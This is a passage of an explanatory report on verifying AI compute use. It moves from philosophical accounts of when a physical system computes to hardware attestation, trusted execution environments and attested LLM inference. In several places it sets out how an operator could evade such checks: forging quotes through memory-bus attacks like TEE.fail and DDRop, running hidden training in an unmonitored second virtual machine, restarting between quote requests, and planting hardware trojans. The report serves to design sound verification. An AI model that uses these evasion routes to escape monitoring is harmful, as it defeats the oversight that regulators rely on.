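The most detailed recent proposal is *The Physical Signature of Computation* (2024), a book by Neal Anderson and Gualtiero Piccinini. Kersten (2026) sets out its four criteria in a generally admiring review, *Neal Anderson & Gualtiero Piccinini, The Physical Signature of Computation*.

- **S**: physical states map onto the inputs, states and outputs of the computation.
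- **P**: each transition in the computation corresponds to one or more lawful physical changes.
- **PCE**, for physical–computational equivalence: each physical state carries the same amount of information about the course of the computation as the symbol it maps to.
- **U**: an agent could use the system to compute.

Anderson and Piccinini call a description "weak" if it meets only S and P, "robust" if it also meets PCE, and "strong" if it meets all four. They say an object really computes if it has a robust description. Kersten in one place lists U among the minimum requirements. But when Marcin Miłkowski pointed out that a mechanism too large for any conceivable agent to manage would fail U, Anderson and Piccinini replied on The Brains Blog that it could still compute, saying explicitly that a system can implement a computation without being usable.

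PCE is the criterion that excludes the rock. The symbol 0 tells us only that a 1 comes next. The temperature *T*, which we paired with 0, tells us that the rock is at the first step out of four, and *T* + 2, which we also paired with 0, tells us that it is at the third. The thermometer gives us more information about where the run has got to than the symbol does. In a well-made logic gate, a slightly higher or lower voltage within the range for 1 leads to the same output, so anyone who knows the exact voltage can predict the computation no better than someone who knows only that it is a 1. (Real gates presumably meet the condition only approximately, since a voltage close to the threshold may go either way.)

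The same criterion deals with objects that have clocks and dials. Kersten reports that Anderson and Piccinini argue that a construction of this type gives at best a weak description, because the clock reading records how far the run has gone and the automaton's state does not. This improves on the counterfactual accounts because it explains what is wrong with the odd groupings of states without specifying which states are natural. Kersten wonders whether the mechanistic account, which Piccinini spent years defending, is now obsolete, and he would have liked more on how the new account fits the way neuroscientists use computational models. Anderson and Piccinini say that the two accounts are compatible, and that their requirement of distinct physical states for each value of each variable is essentially mechanistic.

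### One gate, two functions

One problem remains even if only well-behaved mappings count. For example, a gate might have two inputs and an output voltage that is high only when both input voltages are high. The first three columns below describe this physical behaviour, and the last two express it in symbols under the two possible encodings.

| Input 1 | Input 2 | Output | If high is 1 | If high is 0 |
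|---|---|---|---|---|
| low | low | low | 0, 0 → 0 | 1, 1 → 1 |
| low | high | low | 0, 1 → 0 | 1, 0 → 1 |
| high | low | low | 1, 0 → 0 | 0, 1 → 1 |
| high | high | high | 1, 1 → 1 | 0, 0 → 0 |

The gate computes AND under the usual encoding, because it outputs 1 only when both inputs are 1. Under the reversed encoding, it computes OR, because it outputs 1 when at least one input is 1.

None of the replies to Putnam gives a reason to prefer one of these computations over the other. Both columns cover every possible input, so the counterfactuals hold for both, and the causes are the same. Both also group the voltages naturally, into a high range and a low range. PCE does not seem to help either, because swapping the two labels leaves the amount of information unchanged. Anderson and Piccinini write in their reply to Miłkowski that one system can robustly implement several computations if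 one is embedded in another, and that claims of real indeterminacy rely on mappings that violate PCE. It is difficult to see how that would apply to a simple swap of labels.

Still, the gate's physical behaviour limits which functions we can interpret it as computing. Choosing an encoding separately for each of its three wires gives eight combinations, which produce eight of the sixteen possible functions of two bits. XOR, which outputs 1 when exactly one input is 1, is not among them. The gate produces one voltage in three of the four input cases and the other voltage in the remaining case, while XOR outputs each value in two cases, and relabelling can't change those counts.

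Reversing the encoding can have surprising effects in larger circuits. Suppose a circuit adds two binary numbers, and its designer has connected the unused "carry in" wire to a low voltage. With the encoding reversed, the same circuit computes the sum plus one. For example, given 01 and 10, the circuit originally returns 011, or 1 + 2 = 3. When every bit is reversed, the same voltages represent inputs of 10 and 01 and an output of 100, or 2 + 1 + 1 = 4. Reversing the bits of the fp16 weight we followed down through the A100 would change it from 3.140625 to about −1.43.

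### Content, structure and use

On a semantic account, which Oron Shagrir is a leading defender of, the computation a gate performs depends on what its voltages represent. Suppose the same kind of gate is used in two devices. In a safe with two locks, a high voltage on an input means that someone has turned that lock's key, and a high output opens the door. The safe opens only if both keys have turned, so the gate computes AND. In a burglar alarm, a low voltage on an input means that a sensor has detected someone, and a low output sounds the siren. The siren sounds if either sensor detects someone, so the gate computes OR. The two gates may be physically identical and differ only in their connection to keys or sensors, so a verifier who studied only the gate could not tell which function it computes.

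Some defenders of this view, known as externalists, go further and hold that two physically identical systems can be in different computational states only because their surroundings differ. Internalists look for content that depends only on the system itself. Frances Egan holds that the relevant content is a mathematical function that a theory of the system assigns to it, and that physical duplicates share this content.

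Others think that content doesn't determine which computation a system performs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that computer science does not seem to presuppose representation, and that we may need to identify a computation before we can say what its states represent. In *Individuation Without Representation* (2018), Joe Dewhurst accepts that the gate computes whatever its voltage table describes, and that "AND" and "OR" are two interpretations we add afterwards. Piccinini also identifies computations by the mechanism and the differences it responds to, without appeal to meaning.

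These positions are less opposed than they look, at least for practical purposes. Everyone agrees about the voltage table and that, once an encoding is fixed, there is only one right answer to whether the gate computes AND. None of the positions implies that a gate computes whatever we like. People disagree about whether the word "computation" should apply to the table alone or to the table together with its interpretation.

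Horsman, Stepney and colleagues (2014), in *When does a physical system compute?*, make interpretation part of the definition of computing. They start from physics, where a scientist represents an object by a mathematical model and checks whether the model's prediction agrees closely enough with what the object does. Computing reverses this process. Someone encodes an abstract problem, such as 01 + 10, in the physical state of a device, the device changes according to the laws of physics, and someone decodes the final state as 11. People can rely on the result because engineers have already tested the device with many inputs and have good reason to think that its behaviour matches the arithmetic.

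Horsman and colleagues say that without the encoding and decoding there is no computation, "simply a physical system undergoing evolution". They compare this to Egyptian hieroglyphs, which communicated nothing while nobody could read them. They add that the same device, in the same states, can perform a different computation under a different decoding.

Their definition requires a "computational entity" that does the encoding and decoding, but they insist that this does not make computation subjective. Whether a student with a calculator is entering a problem and reading off the answer is a fact about her, and we can gather evidence about it by watching. The entity need not be human or conscious, since another computer could do the encoding and decoding. Oddly, the definition implies that if the student walks away before reading the display, the calculator was not computing, even though it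 did exactly what it would have done had she stayed. This would be inconvenient for a verifier, because an operator that had trained a forbidden model but not yet used it could say that its server had only changed physical state and had not computed anything.

### Whether computation needs a mapmaker

Lerchner (2026) takes a stronger position in *The Abstraction Fallacy*, which Google DeepMind lists among its publications. He argues that symbolic computation is a "mapmaker-dependent description" rather than an intrinsic physical process. The voltages in a chip vary continuously, and someone has to divide them into a finite set of meaningful states, or "alphabetize" them, before there are any symbols. Lerchner says this requires an active agent that has experiences. He concludes that symbol manipulation alone cannot produce consciousness.

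In *From Maps to Metabolism*, Bishop and Nasuto (2026) are sympathetic to the idea and trace it back through Searle to Alfred Korzybski's remark that the map is not the territory. They explain the mapmaker's role with a robot whose sensors turn heat or light into continuously varying voltages, which a converter then turns into digital states. The converter can do this only because someone outside the system has calibrated it.

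Bishop and Nasuto also consider an objection from mechanistic accounts like Piccinini's: if computation consists in how a mechanism's parts are organised, it is in the mechanism and does not depend on anyone mapping physical states to computational ones. They answer that someone still has to choose which states to distinguish, where the system ends, and how to interpret its states, and that the physical facts do not determine these choices. The AND/OR gate supports them on interpretation. Their answer is less convincing on the other two choices, because PCE limits which states we may group together and Chalmers's account limits how we may divide a system into parts. Mappings that respect such limits are hard to find for a complex computation.

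Horsman and colleagues would dispute the claim that the mapmaker must have experiences. They agree with Lerchner that computing needs an encoding, but on their account a machine can supply it. Even if Lerchner is right about the origin of symbols, evidence can still confirm much about what a chip did once the two sides have agreed on a map. A person decided that, say, 0.6 volts and up should count as 1, but whether a particular wire was at 0.7 volts at noon does not depend on that person. Nor does whether the chip's outputs matched the multiplication table for its inputs.

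### What to settle before looking at the evidence

A dishonest operator would be in Putnam's position if it could choose the map after seeing the evidence. Suppose a meter on the server with eight A100 chips takes one power reading a minute, or 1,440 in 24 hours. If the meter is precise enough, hardly any two readings will be identical. The operator could then make a table that assigns each reading to a step of the declared inference work, but it could also make one that assigns the same readings to the steps of a training run, and both would fit perfectly. Such a table could be made for any set of readings, so the fit would not be evidence that the server did the declared work.

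To avoid this, the verifier should fix the encoding and the admissible mappings before anyone looks at a reading. The two sides could write them down and each keep a digest of the document, so that neither can change it later without the other noticing. For a commercial digital chip, the lowest level is easy to specify because the manufacturer has already set which voltages count as 1, and every other component in the server depends on that convention. Analog devices require more agreement because a voltage can stand for any value in a continuous range. The higher-level choices need more care. The document should state the number format, such as fp16 or bf16, and identify the vocabulary file that pairs token numbers with pieces of text, because without that file the model's outputs are only numbers.

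For readings such as power, the document needs a rule for what each kind of work should look like, and the philosophers' replies suggest three restrictions on that rule. It should stay the same all day, so that nobody can interpret 200 watts one way at noon and another at one o'clock without a reason stated in advance. It should treat similar readings alike, as Godfrey-Smith requires of physical states. And applying it should take far less work than the computation itself, because if the verifier needs a second supercomputer to interpret the first, the second one may be producing the answer. Anderson and Piccinini's similar usability criterion requires the system to do all the computing, with none left to whatever encodes the inputs and reads the outputs. Researchers who try to establish which algorithm a neural network follows face much the same problem of overly flexible mappings.

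One observed run is weak evidence even under a fixed map. In *Counterfactuals cannot count*, a rejoinder to Chalmers, Bishop (2002) defends the limited claim that over a finite period every open system implements the trace of an automaton executing a program. Chalmers had already conceded that Putnam's rock reproduces a trace. A server could also reproduce one by replaying activity that the operator recorded from an honest run. The verifier can guard against this by choosing some of the inputs itself, with timing and contents that the operator cannot predict, and checking that the server responds as the declared model would. The usability criterion similarly requires that agents be able to compute "reliably for inputs of their choosing".

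A gate with two inputs has only four cases, so we can test all of them. But there are about 10⁴⁷⁰ possible prompts of 100 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000, so the verifier can test only a sample. Correct answers also wouldn't show how the server computed them. The two machines both output 0 for every number, though only one of them checks for primes. To find out which program produced the answers, the verifier needs evidence from inside the server.

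## Having the hardware report on itself

Attestation can provide evidence from inside the server because the chip signs a statement about its software. *Attestation in the age of AI* (2026), from the Trusted Computing Group, an industry body that writes attestation standards, says that the manufacturer must also issue a certificate for the chip's key and the verifier must check the signed statement against a policy. The verifier must then grant or withhold something based on the result, because a log that nobody reads does not improve security.

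### From a key in the chip to a signed quote

During production, the manufacturer burns a secret number into fuses on each chip and signs a certificate confirming that the matching public key belongs to a genuine chip. The secret number and the first code the chip runs, stored in read-only memory, form the root of trust. The verifier has to trust them because nothing earlier on the chip can check them.

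When a server starts, it runs a series of programs that each load the next, such as firmware, then a bootloader, then the operating system's kernel. In a measured boot, each program computes the digest of the next one before handing over control. (The name comes from the attestation literature, which calls a digest a "measurement".) The digests go into a register that software cannot set to a value of its choice. Software can only extend it, by the rule

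*R*_new = H(*R*_old ‖ H(component)),

where H is a hash function and ‖ means writing one string after another. If the register starts at 0, a chain of firmware *F*, bootloader *B* and kernel *K* gives

*R*₁ = H(0 ‖ H(*F*)), *R*₂ = H(*R*₁ ‖ H(*B*)), *R*₃ = H(*R*₂ ‖ H(*K*)).

A toy hash can illustrate this. Suppose every digest is a two-digit number, and we extend the register by writing the new digest after the old value and taking the remainder after dividing by 97. The firmware, bootloader and kernel have digests 12, 45 and 30. The register starts at 0, and the firmware's digest changes it to 12. Adding the bootloader's digest gives 1245, which leaves a remainder of 81. Adding the kernel's gives 8130, which leaves 79.

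| Boot chain | Digests in order | Register after each step |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 12, 45, 30 | 12, 81, 79 |
| Altered bootloader | 12, 46, 30 | 12, 82, 82 |
| Bootloader and kernel swapped | 12, 30, 45 | 12, 66, 49 |

A change to one component affects every later value. Order also matters, because the old value goes in front of the new digest. If the rule added up the digests, the first and third rows would have the same total.

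The toy hash is easy to defeat. An altered bootloader could record the kernel's digest as 27 instead of 30, and since 8227 leaves a remainder of 79, the register would end at the original value. With a real 256-bit hash, finding such a number would take about 2²⁵⁶ guesses. The altered bootloader can still record a false digest for the kernel, but the firmware recorded the bootloader's own digest before the bootloader ran, and no later step can remove it.

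To check the server, the verifier sends it a fresh random number, called a nonce. The chip signs the nonce together with the register values, and the signed result is called a quote. The verifier confirms that the certificate leads back to the manufacturer, that the signature is valid and that the nonce is the one it sent. It then compares the register values with reference values computed from known copies of the software. Without the nonce, an operator could start the approved software once, save the quote, and keep sending it while the server ran something else.

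### Trusted execution environments

Measured boot alone leaves the operator's administrators with a lot of power over a running machine. A hypervisor, for example, can normally read and change the memory of the virtual machines it hosts. Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP, two trusted execution environments for server processors, protect a whole virtual machine from the software that hosts it. According to *C8s* (2026), both encrypt all of the virtual machine's memory with keys that the hypervisor never has. Existing programs can run inside such a "confidential virtual machine" without major changes. Older systems such as Intel SGX protected only selected parts of an application, so existing programs needed major changes to use them.

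*PAL*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) explains how Intel TDX produces a quote, which is a signed report about a virtual machine. When the operator creates the virtual machine, trusted Intel software computes a digest of the machine's contents. Software inside the virtual machine can later request a report and add a short string of its own, called the report data. The processor attaches a tag computed with a secret key. A separate protected program checks the tag and signs the report with a certified key. The tag is necessary because the report passes through the operator's hypervisor before it is signed, and the hypervisor could otherwise alter it.

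Most of a large language model's computation runs on accelerators, which the processor's protection does not cover. NVIDIA introduced confidential computing for its accelerators with the Hopper generation, which includes the H100, so the older A100 does not have it. NVIDIA has published little about the internal design. Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, reconstructed the design for the H100 by modifying NVIDIA's open-source drivers and intercepting the data passed between the software and the chip.

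Only one security processor on the H100 can use the fused key. As the chip starts, it combines its fused secret with digests of its firmware to derive another key, the attestation key. It uses this key to sign a report with 64 records of its firmware and settings. The verifier follows a chain of five certificates from the attestation key to NVIDIA's root certificate. It uses its own copy of the root certificate, because a compromised driver could supply a false one, and checks with an NVIDIA service whether any certificate has been revoked. It then downloads signed lists of the expected digests from another NVIDIA service and compares them with the report. The verifier therefore depends on NVIDIA for the chip, the certificates and the expected digests.

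In confidential mode, the H100 also blocks the host from most of the chip's memory and control registers. Gu and colleagues tested this by reading about 4.2 million register addresses from the host. Turning the mode on cut the share that returned a value other than zero or an error from 7.94% to 0.02%, or 1,042 addresses. NVIDIA has not explained what all of these are for, and Gu and colleagues ask it to. The researchers also found that the host could still see and change some of the bookkeeping for management commands sent to the chip. The host couldn't alter the commands, but it might be able to repeat, reorder or skip them.

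### Tying the reports together

Valid reports from a processor and an accelerator do not show that the two are working together, since the operator could take the reports from different machines. One safeguard is to encrypt the traffic between the two devices. Gu and colleagues describe how the driver inside the virtual machine and the accelerator agree on a shared secret at start-up and derive the encryption keys from it. Another safeguard is to put the accelerator's report inside the processor's, so that the processor's signature covers both. The system in *Decentralized Compute on Untrusted Hardware Using Intel TDX and Encrypted CVMs* (2026) does this by placing NVIDIA's report in the report data of the TDX quote.

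The user's connection must also be tied to the attested machine. *Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* (2026) notes that attestation establishes the properties of an environment, and that a further step must connect those properties to whatever receives the user's data. Otherwise, the operator could show users a quote from a trustworthy machine and send their prompts to another one. Commonly, the virtual machine prevents this by generating a key pair in its protected memory and putting a digest of the public key in its report data. If users encrypt their prompts with that public key, only the attested machine can read them.

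These attestations certify which code is running but not where the machine is. *Proof of Cloud* (Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues, 2025) addresses this gap for confidential virtual machines by tying the processor's quote to evidence from a Trusted Platform Module, a separate security component, so that the verifier can confirm that both come from the same physical chassis. The design relies on two independent roots of trust, the chip manufacturer and the infrastructure provider. This works for a customer who trusts the cloud company's statement about its data centre. It works less well when the operator under suspicion is also the infrastructure provider, because the second root of trust is then independent only if someone else installed and certified the module.

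### What it costs and how far it reaches

The chip's generation determines how much of the data is encrypted. In confidential mode, an H100 encrypts the data it exchanges with the processor, but *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) notes that it encrypts neither its own memory nor NVLink, the fast connection between accelerators. The next generation, Blackwell, encrypts both. Gu and colleagues report that newer software lets several H100s serve one confidential virtual machine, but NVIDIA left the NVLink traffic unencrypted for speed.

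*Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) measured how much confidential mode slows a server with eight Blackwell B200 chips by running the same work with the mode on and off. Well-configured inference slowed by about 1–3%. Standard inference software slowed by 30–40% in some configurations, and training on all eight chips slowed by 10–13%. Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, which has a commercial interest in reporting small slowdowns, but they also report the large ones and explain what causes them.

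Encryption hardly slows the arithmetic. The delay comes from communication, because the processor has to encrypt every instruction to start a kernel on the accelerator, which adds about 12 microseconds each time. In a test that imitated one step of text generation, with about 181 kernels, encryption raised the time from 2.6 to 6.4 milliseconds when the processor started each kernel separately, but only from 2.50 to 2.59 milliseconds when it submitted the whole step as a single package. Training is harder to speed up because the chips constantly exchange data over the encrypted NVLink.

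Confidential mode makes the software easier to attest, but it also removes some of the readings that a verifier could have used as a cross-check. NVIDIA disables detailed kernel profiling in this mode so that the contents of protected memory cannot leak through the profiler.

In 2026, the largest unit this protection covers is growing from a server to a rack. NVIDIA says its Vera Rubin NVL72 extends confidential computing across the whole rack, which has 72 accelerators and 36 processors. VentureBeat describes it as the first rack-scale system to do so. A training run on 10,000 chips would still need about 139 of these racks. The verifier would need a quote from each rack and would also have to know that the racks exchanged data only with each other. Asad and Grunseid did not measure traffic between servers, and they expect it to be harder to protect efficiently.

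Large systems also make false alarms expensive. The Trusted Computing Group warns that one bad attestation signal can cause hardware worth millions to be rejected, and that machines with thousands of accelerators need almost every part working. An operator whose quotes often fail for innocent reasons will want exceptions, which a dishonest operator could also exploit.

### What a valid quote proves

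A valid quote proves that someone with access to a particular private key signed specific digests together with the verifier's nonce. Concluding that an approved model answered a particular query takes several more steps.

The verifier first has to believe that the key is inside a genuine chip. Gloria Z (2026) argues in *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* that this is the hardest part to accept. Anyone who can certify keys on the manufacturer's behalf could produce valid quotes for any software without owning a chip. An operator might also extract a key from a real chip by physical attack.

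Even a genuine chip signs only the digests it has, and these may omit something important. Gloria Z reports that the security firm Trail of Bits heavily emphasized such omissions in its audit of WhatsApp's system for private AI. A program can behave very differently depending on its start-up options, environment variables and feature flags. If the digest covers the program but not these settings, an operator can change what the program does without changing the quote.

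The model's weights are the most important case. For our 70-billion-weight model they take up 140 gigabytes, and a server would normally load them from disk after the virtual machine has started, so the digest taken at launch covers the loading program but not the weights. The loading program therefore has to compute the weights' digest itself and either refuse to continue if it is wrong or include it in a later quote. This digest must also change whenever the model does. For example, if a program hashed each weight matrix separately and sorted the digests to hide the model's structure, someone could rearrange matrices of the same size without changing the combined digest, even though this would ruin the model or turn it into a different one.

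Quotes also go out of date, because the launch digest describes the software as it was when it started. If an attacker later exploits a kernel bug to replace programs in memory, the next quote may contain the same launch digest as before. A fresh nonce does not solve this, because it shows only that the chip signed the quote recently, and the digests inside may be hours old. Designers of confidential AI services therefore try to remove everything the service does not need, such as remote login and package managers, so that there is less to attack.

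An ordinary quote does not refer to any particular prompt or answer. Even if the approved program is running correctly, the operator could answer some users from another machine or change their prompts before they reach the program.

A digest identifies a program exactly but doesn't show what the program does, so a verifier who receives an unfamiliar digest learns only that it doesn't recognise the program. The Trusted Computing Group likewise says that a software hash becomes meaningful only when it is tied to something like an audit. Even when the digest is familiar, the verifier relies on whoever examined the program to have noticed its bugs.

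Finally, a quote covers only one virtual machine on the computer. Gloria Z calls this a "gaping hole", because the hypervisor could start a second confidential virtual machine with a different model and no monitoring. The isolation that protects users' data would also hide the undeclared work. In her example, a data centre has 10,000 accelerators that each do 10¹⁵ operations a second. If 1% of that capacity went unreported, it would perform 10²⁴ operations in about 116 days, enough to reach the strict threshold in a treaty that her host institute has proposed.

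### Attesting behaviour instead of code

Researchers noticed the gap between identity and behaviour long before large language models. *Semantic Remote Attestation* (Haldar, Chandra and Franz, 2004) called existing methods "static, inexpressive" and proposed attesting what a program does. The proposal uses a language-based virtual machine, such as the one that runs Java programs. Unlike the virtual machines above, this is a program that interprets other programs. Because it handles every step of the program it runs, it can observe the program's properties or enforce rules, such as not sending certain data over the network. The verifier checks the virtual machine's digest in the usual way and then relies on the virtual machine for everything else. Haldar and colleagues built a prototype with two applications, a peer-to-peer network protocol and a distributed computing program.

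With this method, a verifier can confirm a property of many unexamined programs by examining the one program that runs them. On an AI server, that program might be an inference runtime that accepts any model file but keeps the weights read-only, so that no model it runs can be trained. The method works for properties that a program can check mechanically, such as whether the weights ever change, but not for properties such as whether a model ever helps someone break into a network.

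In property-based attestation, a third party examines software configurations and publishes a list of those that have a given property. The verifier then checks whether the digest in the quote is on the list. In some schemes, the operator can prove that it is without revealing which configuration it uses. The verifier doesn't have to assess each software version itself, but it has to trust the third party, which has to revise the list after each update.

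*Laminator* (2024) applied this idea to machine learning. It runs an operation such as training or testing inside a trusted execution environment, computes digests of all inputs and outputs, and puts them in a quote. The result is a signed statement that a particular dataset and training program produced a particular model. Laminator used Intel SGX on ordinary processors with small classifiers, a setup too limited for a language model.

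Its successor, PAL*M (Chantasantitam and colleagues), combines Intel TDX with an H100. For a single answer, it computes digests of the prompt, the model, the answer and the tokenizer, which splits text into tokens. It puts these in the report data along with the nonce and the name of the operation, and includes the H100's own attestation. For a conversation, it adds a digest of the earlier prompts and answers. The quote then links an answer to the model that produced it, which an ordinary quote does not do.

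Computing a digest of the model takes time. Attesting a single prompt to a 15-gigabyte model with 8 billion weights increased the total time from about 15 to 43 seconds, including 27 seconds of hashing. In a session of 50 prompts, the system hashed the model only once, and the total rose from 227 to 256 seconds. At the same speed, hashing our 140-gigabyte model would take about four minutes, which is acceptable once a day but too slow for every prompt.

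A training dataset may be too large for protected memory, so the program reads it from the operator's disk in random order, and the operator could change a record between one reading and the next. As the program reads each record, PAL*M hashes it to a large number. It multiplies these numbers together and keeps the remainder after division by a 2,048-bit prime. The result is the same in any reading order, whereas an ordinary chain of digests would give a different result for each order. PAL*M also attaches each record's position before hashing, so that swapping two records changes the product. For records *a* and *b* in positions 1 and 2, the product is h(*a*‖1) × h(*b*‖2), whichever the program reads first. If the operator swaps them on disk, the product becomes h(*b*‖1) × h(*a*‖2).

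For a small model with 124 million weights, this added 5.6% to the training time. Chantasantitam and colleagues also used an automated tool to check that an attacker who controls the host could not forge or replay the statements. That result assumes that the Intel and NVIDIA hardware works as intended, and it excludes physical attacks. They leave training across many machines, some of which might be corrupted, to future work. This is a serious gap for verification, because the training runs of most concern to regulators all use many machines.

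Attested statements can form a chain. One might attest that a model with a certain digest got a certain score on a safety test, and another that a model with the same digest answered a certain prompt. Together, they show that the model that answered is the one that got the score, but not that the test was a good one. Zero-knowledge proofs could replace the trusted hardware in such statements, but they would take much more computation.

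### Publishing the software

All these methods rely on someone having examined a program, and on that program being the one whose digest is in the quote. A reproducible build helps show that the two match. The developer fixes the version of every tool and library, so anyone who compiles the same source code gets an identical binary and therefore the same digest. Gloria Z notes that reproducible builds are still far from normal practice, and that many developers instead use an outside build service that signs a statement about what it compiled. If everyone uses the same compromised compiler, of the type Thompson described, a reproducible build doesn't reveal it.

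A transparency log is a public list of released software. People can add entries, but nobody can change or remove one without detection. Users' devices can refuse to connect to any server whose digest is not on the list. A company could still release a malicious version, but it would have to do so in public, and it couldn't secretly give one user a different version. The Trusted Computing Group cautions that a log does not guarantee that anyone inspected the software.

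Operators may be reluctant to publish their inference programs, which contain valuable engineering. Secret weights are less of a problem for an auditor, because the program uses them only as numbers to multiply. Gloria Z leaves open whether auditors could reason reliably about a program after seeing only part of it. An operator could show the full source code to a few auditors in confidence and publish only the digest, but everyone else would then have to trust those auditors.

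### The server with eight chips

The operator in our example cannot use most of this, because A100 chips have no confidential mode. If the server's main processor supports TDX or SEV-SNP, the operator could provide a quote for the software on that processor. The verifier would then learn which program was preparing work for the accelerators, but not whether the eight chips received that work unaltered or were working for that program at all.

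Attestation could support much more of an equivalent claim about eight B200s. The certificates would identify eight genuine chips. The quote would contain the digests of the inference program and, if that program hashes what it loads, of the approved weights. Statements like those in PAL*M could link the day's conversations to the model. The 40% figure would have to come from the program's own records, because a quote contains no count of operations. An audited program could count the tokens it processed, and the verifier could multiply that count by the 140 billion operations each token needs.

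To show that the server trained nothing, attestation must cover all eight chips for the whole day. Otherwise, the operator could give the attested virtual machine four chips and train on the rest. The operator could also answer a request for a quote at noon, restart the server with a training program, and bring back the approved software before the next request. Frequent requests at random times make such a restart riskier but don't rule it out. A better method would rely on the accelerators deleting their session keys when they reset. The attested program could keep the same session with all eight chips for 24 hours and sign a message every minute with a key that exists only in its protected memory. A restart would destroy the key, and handing a chip to another program would end the session.

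If auditors have also confirmed that the inference program cannot train, the unused 60% of capacity would not be a problem, because no other program could use the chips while they were idle. Gu and colleagues did not test this arrangement, and it would work only if the chips' protections held against an operator with physical access to the server.

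## Whether the reporting hardware can be trusted

The companies that make these protections do not claim that they work against someone who can open the server. *TEE.fail*, a 2025 study from Georgia Tech and Purdue University, explains that manufacturers designed confidential computing for cloud customers, who upload their data to remote machines they do not control. A cloud company has little reason to attack its own customers, so the designers mostly had to worry about intruders and rogue administrators working through software. In AI verification, the operator under suspicion owns the server and can open it at any time, practise on spare machines and choose who is in the room.

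### What the manufacturers promise

Google reviewed Intel TDX 1.5 and described its threat model, which lists the attackers the design should stop. TDX is meant to keep a virtual machine's data secret and unaltered even if an attacker controls the hypervisor, the operating system and the BIOS (the firmware that starts the computer). The threat model does not cover availability, because the host can always refuse to run the virtual machine. A customer whose machine stops working can complain or go elsewhere, but a verifier who stops receiving quotes can't tell a power cut from a hidden training run. An agreement would therefore need to set a limit on missing quotes.

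Keysight (2025), a maker of electronic test equipment, says that threat models for confidential computing have always excluded physical attacks. This also applies to accelerators. Ansari quotes a RAND report which found that the H100's security features "do not protect the operation of the GPU itself from physical attack". NVIDIA built those features for clouds where several customers share the hardware.

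### Attacks on the connection to memory

In autumn 2025, researchers published three studies of attacks that use physical access to the connection between a processor and its memory chips. The processor encrypts data sent over this connection, but each team defeated the protection with a small, cheap device. A fourth study, DDRop, followed in 2026.

| Study | Reported equipment cost | What the researchers showed |
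|---|---|---|
| WireTap | up to $1,000 | Broke the secrecy and attestation of Intel SGX |
| Battering RAM | under €50 | Extracted protected data from cloud servers and defeated attestation |
| TEE.fail | under $1,000 | Broke Intel TDX, AMD SEV-SNP and the attestation of NVIDIA accelerators |
| DDRop | under $200 | Took full control of virtual machines protected by Intel TDX and forged their attestation, with more limited effects on AMD |

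WireTap and Battering RAM worked only on servers with DDR4, an older generation of memory. TEE.fail also works on DDR5, which the latest protected processors use. *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (Schneier, 2025) relays a description of TEE.fail as a three-minute attack that also requires control of the operating system's kernel. That requirement would hinder a burglar but not the server's operator, who already controls the kernel.

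For verification, the loss of attestation matters more than the loss of secrecy. Intel confirmed that the WireTap and Battering RAM methods work against SGX attestation keys. Anyone with such a key can sign a quote (an attestation report) for software that the machine never ran. Accelerators are affected too, because NVIDIA's scheme relies on a confidential virtual machine on the main processor. According to the TEE.fail researchers, cited in SecurityWeek, their attack "also breaks GPU attestation". An operator with eight B200s could therefore produce valid-looking quotes for an approved language model while the chips trained a different one.

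Intel and AMD replied that they had never promised to stop these attacks. Intel repeated in its security announcement *TEE.fail* (2025) that such attacks are out of scope. For the two DDR4 studies, it pointed to a limit it had published in 2021 and declined to issue a CVE, an entry in the public catalogue of security flaws. It added that another memory-encryption mode, which also checks whether data have changed, can provide additional protection. AMD wrote in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it planned no mitigations. Both companies responded similarly to DDRop, according to SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses*, which also reports that a simple software patch is not feasible.

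Manufacturers sometimes fix flaws that they consider out of scope. AMD released updates for one such flaw, described in *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution*, which requires physical access to exploit. Both companies also issued software fixes after an earlier memory attack in 2024, according to KU Leuven, whose researchers worked on that attack and on Battering RAM. But manufacturers decide whether to issue such fixes, and a verifier cannot base an agreement on a protection that the manufacturer doesn't offer.

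Some attacks need no physical access. Tom's Hardware describes a flaw that let a malicious cloud host forge AMD's attestation reports through the motherboard's firmware, which AMD's threat model already treats as untrusted. Khandelwal's *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* describes another attack, Mior, that can fake the signed report if the attacker controls the hypervisor and the BIOS, as an operator does. These flaws are easier for a verifier to deal with than physical attacks, because the manufacturer has a reason to fix them and the verifier can refuse reports from machines with old firmware.

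The link between a quote and the user's connection can also fail. SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) reports that Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden and his colleagues tested seven ways of making this link, and none prevented an attacker from diverting the connection. The client checks a legitimate server but encrypts its data for a compromised one. The problem affected Meta's private AI processing for WhatsApp, among other systems. An operator that can compromise one machine may therefore be able to pass the client's check using quotes from an uncompromised one.

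### Changes made before the operator gets the chip

A hardware trojan is a malicious change to a circuit. An attacker can insert one in the design files, at the factory, or during packaging. A trojan in the root of trust might leak the attestation key, or sign a false digest when it receives a secret signal. Ansari considers trojans a more serious threat from states than attacks on individual chips, because a single change affects a whole production run.

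Either side may have reason to fear a trojan in the chips. The verifier may suspect that chips made in the operator's country sign false reports. The operator may suspect that chips made in the verifier's country leak information about its work or can be switched off remotely.

Chip imaging can reveal trojans added after the design was finished. Specialists remove the casing, strip the chip layer by layer, photograph each layer under an electron microscope and compare the images with the design files. An H100 has 80 billion transistors, so software has to do most of the comparing. Stripping destroys the chip, so the verifier can image only a sample of the chips and has to infer that the rest are the same.

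A trojan in the original design would pass this test, since the chip would match its design files. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees Part III*, mention long-standing speculation that the US National Security Agency planted subtle weaknesses in two encryption standards, DES and Dual_EC_DRBG, even though both were public and any expert could read them. They suggest a detailed international review in which the designers justify every choice, because a choice with no good technical reason would then stand out. They expect this to work better for a chip's logic than for its physical defences, which are harder to verify formally.

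### Chips that make mistakes

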